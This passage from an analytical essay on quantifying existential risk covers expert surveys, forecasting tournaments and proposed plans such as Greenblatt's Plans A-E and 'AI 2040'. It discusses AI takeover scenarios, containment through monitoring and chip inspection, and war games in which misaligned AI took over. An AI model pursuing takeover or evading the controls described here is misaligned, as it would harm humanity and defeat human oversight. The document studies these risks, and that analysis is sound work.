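Other evidence is consistent with the limits. Fossil mammals died out at rates below them, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By one estimate, large supervolcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but humans survived the most severe eruption of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

The earlier comparison of launch dates used a background hazard of 0.1% a year, about 14 times the highest natural rate in this table. Almost all of that hazard would therefore have to come from dangers that people create. The limits apply only to extinction, not to the collapse of industrial civilisation, which is too young for the fossil record to show how easily it collapses.

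### Nuclear war and engineered disease

The same method gives almost no information about nuclear weapons, because humanity's 81 years of surviving with them are compatible with almost any level of danger. A yearly extinction risk of 2.8% would leave a one in ten chance of surviving that long, and a 94% chance of extinction over a century.

Analysts can instead multiply the chance of a nuclear war by the chance that such a war would cause human extinction. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. With Kennedy's lower figure, the risk for that year would be 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. But this estimate relies on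 Kennedy's impression in the middle of a crisis and an assumed chance of extinction.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation (a US research organisation), and two colleagues studied the second factor, whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. These findings concern only literal extinction, whereas Cappelen and colleagues would also count it as a failure to survive if the population stayed as small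 as 800,000 for thousands of years.

Ord estimates all these risks in *The Precipice*. For the century after 2020, he gives about 1 in 10,000 for natural risks, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. The figure for natural risks is consistent with the upper limit implied by *Homo*'s two million years of survival. The estimates for engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are based on the least data, and they make up most of his total of 1 in 6.

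To use a figure like this in the survival formula, an analyst has to convert it into a hazard rate, h = −ln(1 − p) / t. Excluding AI risk, Ord's total is about 7%, or a hazard rate of about 0.07% a year. His full one in six converts to 0.18% a year, but using that rate would count AI risk twice if the model also had a separate transition risk for the launch.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have polled their colleagues about AI takeover for over fifty years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early-1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual takeover by machines considered the risk negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial.

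In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked poll respondents to assume that machines would one day do most jobs as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome, "existential catastrophe". The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI in Oxford, but 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The conference-goers also had the highest response rate (65%, against 10% for the Greek members), which raised the overall average. Weighting the four groups equally would give 14%.

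A much larger survey took place in autumn 2023. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

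| Cause in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second line gives a higher probability than the first, which is inconsistent because a catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a mechanism probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The hundred-year limit made little difference, perhaps because respondents expected most of the danger to come this century or because they paid little attention to the limit.

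The first line also gives two possible values for the same input, a median and a mean three times as large. The median represents a typical researcher's estimate. The mean is pulled up by a minority with very high estimates, and is what someone would believe if they thought each respondent was equally likely to be right. A survival analysis needs an average over scenarios, so the mean is the more natural choice if the analyst is willing to take the extreme answers at face value.

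### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, therefore brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the design. Over four months in 2022, 169 forecasters went through four stages of prediction and discussion, with incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median results for all causes by 2100:

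| | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The gap was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it did not.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a follow-up project that examined why 22 people disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both used a strict definition that required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a comfortable but permanent loss of control would not count.

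The participants searched for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, but they estimated that the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI. Misunderstanding each other's arguments, or expecting different things by 2030, therefore explains little of the dispute. The groups differ more about how quickly the world will change after 2030, and about how much to trust a theoretical argument for something that has never happened.

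The short-term record of the experts and superforecasters doesn't show which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Someone whose low estimate of that risk depended on slow AI progress should have raised it by now, but someone whose estimate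 is low because they think it very hard to kill everybody has less reason to.

### The newest panels

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked panelists about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

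| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100. AI accounted for about two-thirds of the total risk in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. These figures are useful for a model that includes background dangers, but they include disasters far short of extinction, since one that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about seven billion people alive.

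*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of losses. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

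If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The experts on LEAP gave at most a one in four chance, by 2031, of an AI disaster that kills just 50 people or costs $100 billion. The categories in the Delphi study overlap heavily, and its catastrophes include harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the difference. Asking people to spread 100% over five levels of severity, for one risk after another, may also lead them to put too much on the top level. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

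### How a near-term event can change a long-term estimate

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to learn from their mistakes, but they can decide in advance which earlier events should change their minds. A conditional question asks for the probability of a distant outcome U if some earlier event C happens, and again if it doesn't. The answers have to satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

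Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5%, and would raise this to 23% after an event that has a 10% chance of happening. If the event does not happen, the estimate has to fall to 3%, because 0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 3 = 5. People who would become more worried after a warning sign, but no less worried if it never came, are contradicting themselves. Learning whether the event happens will change the forecaster's estimate by 3.6 percentage points on average. An event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has a one in a thousand chance of happening is much less useful to ask about, because the answer will change the estimate by less than 0.2 points on average.

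McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this idea to find good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and which plausible events would substantially change their answers. They then wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, each precise enough for a judge to settle. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freeze assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

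Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their views would change if it happened. The new questions about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, provided only about 6% of the maximum possible information.

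Experts placed more value on questions about whether alignment had succeeded, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants. If the pattern holds, results from alignment tests would change the experts' estimates, but the superforecasters' estimates would change little until AI had hurt people.

### What can go wrong with elicited numbers

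How a question is asked can affect estimates more than what the respondents know. In one experiment by the tournament's researchers, described by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. AI researchers' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, those asked about machines outperforming people at every task gave an even chance of this by 2047, while those asked about machines being able to take over every occupation gave an even chance by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

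Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions adopted the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Others suspect that people write "5%" when they mean "almost never". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, which would be surprising if more thought usually lowered them.

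The estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean of 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias by not mentioning risk in its invitation, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce that result. But this means the median partly reflects the answers of people who had hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

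Asking more respondents helps only if their errors are partly independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the first question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models were probably trained on the same texts, including the surveys, so their agreement adds very little new evidence.

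Very small probabilities are hard to check, even in principle. If a forecaster says 0.1% on 38 independent questions and the true chance is 1% each time, there is a 68% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster looks perfect. It would take about 300 questions to reduce that chance to 5%. No existing track record could distinguish the superforecasters' 0.12% from a figure ten times higher.

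There is also no useful way to score forecasts of extinction. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 this decade, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to show that a forecast of 0% was wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points from AI. The same scoring problem applies there, so these users had little to gain from getting the answer right.

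One way around the problem is to have people predict what a panel will say later, which organisers can check. LEAP did this when it asked what percentage of its members would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that LEAP then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, since a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while giving no chance to a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone who had weighted scenarios with the original figures would have needed to correct their model too.

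### Why use the numbers at all

Vermeer's team at RAND doubted that such probabilities help policymakers, and instead worked out what an AI would need to cause extinction. Grace argues in the AI Impacts document that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government that decides whether to rush or restrict a technology is already relying on a guess about its dangers. If nobody writes the guess down, the decision depends on the private assumptions of whoever is in charge. Grace accepts that the survey's forecasts are rough and that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better.

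Numbers also make mistakes visible. Researchers rated one kind of AI catastrophe as more likely than all kinds together, and nobody would have noticed if they had answered "possible" and "quite possible". Pooling forecasts also helps, at least in the short term, since the median forecast in the tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's. These benefits justify running the model with 1%, 5% and 20% to see whether the recommended strategy changes, but not entering 5% as if it were a measurement.

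### From overall risk to risk under a strategy

Most surveys ask only for an overall risk, which combines the danger of each strategy with a forecast of which one the world will follow. An analyst cannot separate the two without further assumptions. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 10%, and thinks a race is 70% likely and a treaty 30% likely. Then the risk under a race is at most 14.3% (if a treaty carries none), and the risk under a treaty is at most 33.3% (if a race carries none), so either strategy could be the more dangerous one. If the analyst assumes that a race is three times as dangerous as a treaty, the risks are 12.5% for the race and 4.2% for the treaty, but their ranking comes entirely from that assumption and not from the survey.

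LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress are more helpful, but they are not estimates of what a slowdown would achieve. Progress might be slow because of a treaty, a technical barrier or a war, and each brings different dangers. The scenarios also specify the speed of progress only until 2030, so the 2% for the slow world includes the risk that AI speeds up later. The forecasters' written reasons give some support to a causal reading, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. The mitigations in the Delphi study are closer to a policy, but the study looks only five years ahead and its catastrophes fall far short of extinction.

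The 2023 survey asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. They were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which rules out rivals who refuse to slow down. A few individuals attach conditions to their estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

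An analyst who can reach experts should ask them the missing questions. Each question should be conditional on something an actor can choose, such as "the United States and China sign a treaty next year", so that respondents allow for the chance that the treaty fails. The condition "a treaty stops AI development" would assume success. Each person should answer for every strategy, because differences between people could easily hide the differences between strategies. If the same people also give their overall estimate and the probability of each strategy, the analyst can check whether their answers are consistent.

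## Comparing plans by the risk under each

Nobody can estimate the risk of a plan until the plan is specific enough that two people would picture the same thing. "Slow down AI" is too vague, because one person might picture a company that waits two weeks before using a new model for research, and another might picture a treaty that postpones superintelligence by ten years. At a minimum, an analyst has to state who acts, how much time this gains, what people do with that time, and what ends the plan.

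How much time a slowdown gains depends largely on who slows down. A company or country that slows down alone gains roughly the length of its lead, because after that its rivals set the pace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

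How a plan ends is the easiest part to leave out of a risk estimate. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan for an imaginary AI developer called Magma and lists three outcomes that would end the plan. Magma might automate its research and safety work, so that its human researchers can retire. The leading developers might agree to a long pause of, say, more than four months. Or Magma might willingly let others overtake it. Humanity could still be in great danger after any of these, so an estimate of the risk under Magma's plan also needs an estimate of the risk after it ends.

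### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans in descending order of the political will they require:

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly under control |
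| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, from its own lead | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

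Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This advice makes sense, despite Plan A's much lower risk, once the analyst accounts for how likely each plan is.

The plans correspond to levels of political will, which no single actor can choose. The head of an AI company can decide whether to use the company's lead to work on safety, which is roughly the choice between C and D, but cannot make governments cooperate for ten years.

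### AI 2040 and its rivals

The best-known plan of this kind appeared on 9 July 2026. It came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's new essay, *AI 2040*, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. The six authors include Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents the plan, also called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

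The deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* starts with chips, because only a few companies can design or make the ones that advanced AI needs. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, mostly to giant data centres that are hard to hide. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips to data centres that the other can inspect, so neither has to trust the other.

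With this in place, the two governments forbid companies to let AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Companies have to publish how they train their models, which lets others catch up and makes dangerous practices visible. If the deal breaks down, each side can also have any data centres destroyed that were built after it was made. In the mid-2030s, development pauses once AI systems match the best human experts. Guards and monitoring could probably still contain such systems, and billions of them would work on alignment. If they don't solve it by 2040, the pause continues.

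In 80,000 Hours' July interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he and his co-authors give Plan A, "or something like it", a 5% to 20% chance of adoption. Even if it is adopted, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe, most probably in the early years, when they have the least experience.

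The 15% depends heavily on help from AI. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years. Nate Soares doubts this. In comments reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He still thinks an attempt at Plan A could help, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

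The authors considered four other options:

- **Plan D** is the default, in which companies race at full speed.
- **Plan C** adds modest regulation, which can slow American companies by a few months at most before China catches up.
- **Plan B** adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to buy more time.
- **Plan S** shuts AI development down.

Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that a shutdown would probably not last, and companies would then go back to racing. A shutdown would also give up the benefits of AI and might let a secret project catch up. He says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced countries could keep a deal for decades. How convinced he would need to be depends on the risk if the shutdown lasts, the risk if it fails, and the risk under Plan A. If a lasting shutdown carried a 5% risk and a broken one 60%, Plan S would be less risky than Plan A, at 15%, only if the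 chance of the shutdown lasting exceeded about 82%.

These letters don't mean the same thing as in Greenblatt's earlier list. His Plan D includes a team trying to make a racing company safer, while Plan D in *AI 2040* means doing nothing special. Even the risks given for the two Plan As are hard to compare, because one is a 7% risk of AI takeover and the other is a 15% risk of "total catastrophe". An analyst who takes a plan's risk from one list and its probability from the other may be multiplying figures for different plans.

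### Combining risks and adoption odds

The overall risk is the average of the risks under each plan, weighted by how likely the world is to follow it. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues. Suppose every alternative to Plan A carries a 60% risk, compared with 15% for Plan A. If Plan A has a 5% chance of being adopted, the overall risk is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 60%, or 57.8%. If it has a 20% chance, the overall risk is 51%. Someone who thinks Plan A is excellent could therefore still expect a catastrophe if they think it is unlikely to be adopted.

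The odds of adoption are the product of the odds of several steps. Kokotajlo names three that seem unlikely: a major deal with China, making companies go much slower than they could, and full transparency about research. For the overall chance to be between 5% and 20%, these steps need an average probability of about 37% to 58%, each given that the earlier ones happen. Those probabilities are high for steps that seem unlikely, but the steps are not independent, because a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would probably also be willing to restrain its own companies.

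Forecasts of what politicians will accept are not very reliable. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is feasible now, but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has transformed things. Mowshowitz cites Covid, when governments shut down much of the economy and handed out trillions within months of the first cases. The odds that governments adopt a plan can therefore rise quickly, but they may not.

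The list of plans also has to be complete, since their probabilities must add up to 100%. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that none of the listed options has the US government taking over the AI companies. If nationalisation has a 15% chance, the other plans share only 85%, and the forecaster has to estimate the risk under nationalisation too.

### Improving a likely plan or promoting a better one

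The table below shows why Greenblatt might recommend working on Plans C and D. Only the 7% and the 75% are his. The other figures are made up for illustration.

| Plan | Chance that the world follows it | Risk under it | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| C | 25% | 25% | 6.25 points |
| D | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15 points |
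| **Total** | **100%** | | **43.1 points** |

Making a plan safer reduces the overall risk by the plan's probability times the reduction in its risk. If researchers cut the risk under Plan D from 50% to 45%, the total would fall by 0.40 × 5, or 2 percentage points. If they eliminated the risk under Plan A, the total would fall by only 0.35 points, because the world will probably never follow Plan A.

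Shifting probability from one plan to a safer one reduces the overall risk by the amount shifted times the difference between the two plans' risks. Shifting one percentage point from Plan D to Plan A therefore reduces the risk by 0.01 × 43, or 0.43 percentage points. Matching the 2-point reduction from improving Plan D would take a shift of 4.65 percentage points, which would nearly double the chance of Plan A. Which is easier depends on a person's role. A safety researcher at an AI company may have a real chance of improving Plan D and almost none of bringing about a treaty, while the reverse may be true of a diplomat.

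Campaigns for an ambitious plan can also partly succeed. Suppose a campaign for Plan A moves 5 points of probability out of Plan D, but only 1 point goes to Plan A and the other 4 go to Plan C. The overall risk falls by 1.43 points, and 70% of that reduction comes from the shift to Plan C. Greenblatt seems to have something like this in mind when he says that the plan in *AI 2040* is unlikely to happen but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile, in part because a partial or worse version would still help. This is compatible with his advice to concentrate on Plans C and D.

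Some work would make a deal both more likely and safer. One example is developing the devices that inspectors would need under *AI 2040* to monitor what chips are doing. 80,000 Hours quotes Kokotajlo as saying that inspectors without such devices could still enforce a deal by checking that the chips were switched off, but that this would be very costly because the chips would no longer serve customers. He estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars. If they already existed, a deal would be cheaper to sign and harder to cheat on.

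The two aims can also conflict. Better safety methods for a race might persuade a company that it doesn't need to slow down. In the table, suppose the work that cuts the risk under Plan D to 45% also moves 3 points of probability from Plan C to Plan D. The gain is then 1.4 points instead of 2, so an analyst who held the probabilities fixed would overstate it by more than 40%.

### Why the risk given a plan is not the effect of the plan

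The difference in risk between two plans is often not what humanity would gain by switching, though all these calculations treat it that way. Worlds that adopt a strict international deal probably differ in other ways from worlds that don't. They may have had clearer warning signs, more competent governments and more trust between rivals. Some of these differences would have made them safer even without the deal.

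Suppose that a fifth of possible worlds are favourable in this sense:

| World | Share of worlds | Chance of adopting the plan | Risk with the plan | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 20% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Unfavourable | 80% | 2.5% | 40% | 60% |

The plan lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in every world. It has a 12% chance of adoption, and most worlds that adopt it are favourable, so the average risk is 15% among worlds that adopt it and 56.6% among those that don't. The 12% and the 15% both fit Kokotajlo's figures. Anyone who compared the two averages would overestimate the plan's effect at almost 42 points. If a government imposed the plan on a world picked at random, the risk would be 34%, more than double the 15% that forecasters would correctly report for worlds that adopt it.

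Statisticians call this confounding. It can also make a good plan look harmful, if governments adopt it mainly when things are going badly. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. In hard worlds the plan cuts the risk from 80% to 50%, and governments adopt it 30% of the time. In easy worlds it cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, but governments see little reason for it and adopt it only 2% of the time. The average risk is then 47.5% in worlds with the plan and 45% in worlds without it, even though the plan reduces the risk in both hard and easy worlds.

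It isn't obvious which of these patterns is more realistic. In *AI 2040*, a series of alarming events persuades the American government to seek a deal, and those events might mean that the AI systems are unusually dangerous. But a deal requires two capable governments, which would probably handle other problems well.

Greenblatt's figures raise the same difficulty. Risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, but governments and companies also take the danger more seriously under Plan A. Under Plan E, they might waste ten extra years if they had them. Part of the 68-point difference therefore comes from their greater concern for safety, and extra time alone would not produce that part.

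War games partly avoid the problem, because the organisers can decide that a deal exists instead of waiting for the players to reach one. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin shortly before AI automates AI research, and the players decide what to do. In about ten, the organisers stipulated that the United States and China had already informally agreed on something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these games went much better on average.

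This is still weak evidence for the size of the effect. The organisers stipulated goodwill between governments as well as the deal, so the games don't show what would happen if distrustful governments signed one. Ten games is also a very small sample, and in the standard games the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, which may determine the outcome. The failures are perhaps more informative. In roughly two of the games, governments restricted computing power severely without making research transparent. Few people could study advanced systems, so alignment research made little progress in the time gained. After a few years a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

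To estimate the effect of a plan, an analyst should hold the world fixed and change only the decision. For example, the analyst might describe a situation in which an AI system has escaped from a laboratory, both presidents are worried, and China has offered to talk. The analyst would then ask for the risk if the American president accepts the offer and the risk if he or she refuses, instead of the risk "if the United States and China adopt Plan A". Repeating this for several situations gives a table like the one above, with an effect in each row.

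Which row to use depends on who is deciding. A president who has a serious offer from China already knows that the world is fairly favourable, and in the first example should compare 10% with 30%. A campaigner needs to know about the worlds in which the campaign would determine whether the plan is adopted. These may be less favourable than the worlds that would have adopted the plan anyway, so 15% could be too optimistic for the campaigner.

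### "Selective optimism"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a different criticism of *AI 2040* in an essay that calls it an "optimistic forecast". The AI Futures Project paid Ngo as a part-time consultant to develop and write his criticisms, so he warns readers that he is not fully unbiased. The project asked him to publish the criticisms alongside the launch but did not review the text.

Ngo's first complaint is that readers cannot tell which parts of the scenario the authors want and which they include for realism. The obvious example is the handover of power to AI in 2040, which might be the best future the authors can imagine or the best they consider feasible. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, since most people could not understand and consent to such a change within a couple of years. He suggests removing all dates after the start of the deal. Mowshowitz replies that a story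 like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked a version without them. He reports that Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates hopes from predictions. Kokotajlo says that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, though he concedes that the authors could have made this clearer.

The 5% to 20% chance of adoption covers Plan A "or something like it", which includes weaker deals, but the 15% risk may apply only to a deal close to the full plan. Suppose that the full plan has a 4% chance of adoption and a 15% risk, while weaker versions have an 8% chance and a 35% risk. The average risk under "something like Plan A" is then 28%, nearly double the figure for the full plan. If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions work reasonably well, the difference is smaller. The two war games in which governments left out transparency suggest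 that some omissions would be harmful.

Ngo also objects to treating a race between the United States and China as the natural course of events. He expects AI to disrupt politics within both countries long before superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious. An international deal would then be more robust if it grew out of domestic regulation. Larsen defends the emphasis on the race because people in Washington already think in those terms. Kokotajlo, however, now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy.

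The third disagreement is about speed. Ngo argues that AI has affected the world much less than its test results suggested it would, and that anyone forecasting a sudden leap in its power needs to explain why this gap will close. Kokotajlo answers that AI companies' revenues have grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself an important effect on the world. If Ngo is right, the risk without a deal is lower than the authors believe, and a strict deal helps less.

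Events since July support this point, at least for research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic more than they had expected. They all now think AI systems will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

This is a problem for the plan as written, because the deal in its scenario starts in 2029 and a government that followed the published timetable would probably act too late. The risk and adoption figures from July therefore need revising, and they may not move in the same direction. Faster progress leaves less time to negotiate but may frighten governments into trying. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

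### What a short wait is worth

The same reasoning applies to much smaller steps. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait to which Anthropic has committed delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new model. It is still far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

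Greenblatt's figures can be used to roughly convert days into risk. Plan A gains about ten years over Plan E and has 68 percentage points less risk, an average reduction of 0.019 points a day. At that rate, 37 days would reduce risk by about 0.7 points, and 126 days by about 2.3 points. These estimates are biased upward because they attribute the whole difference in risk to time. They also assume that every day reduces risk equally, which may bias them downward, since the first months of safety work on very advanced systems probably help more than the last.

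Anthropic could also use its two weeks to test each new model more thoroughly, which would improve Plan C or D. The wait might also make larger steps more likely. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown or shutdown. In the illustrative table, moving 1.6 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by about 0.7 points, as much as the 37 days themselves. But the wait could make larger steps less likely if it convinced governments that companies can manage the danger on their own.

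## Choosing when to build, and what waiting costs

As safety work succeeds, each further year of delay removes less risk because less is left to remove, while background dangers continue to threaten a world without superintelligence. Eventually, another year of delay adds more risk than it removes. That rough conversion misses this because it values every day of delay equally, so it gives no reason ever to stop waiting. Binder's 2021 model shows when further delay starts to increase the overall risk.

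### Binder's model

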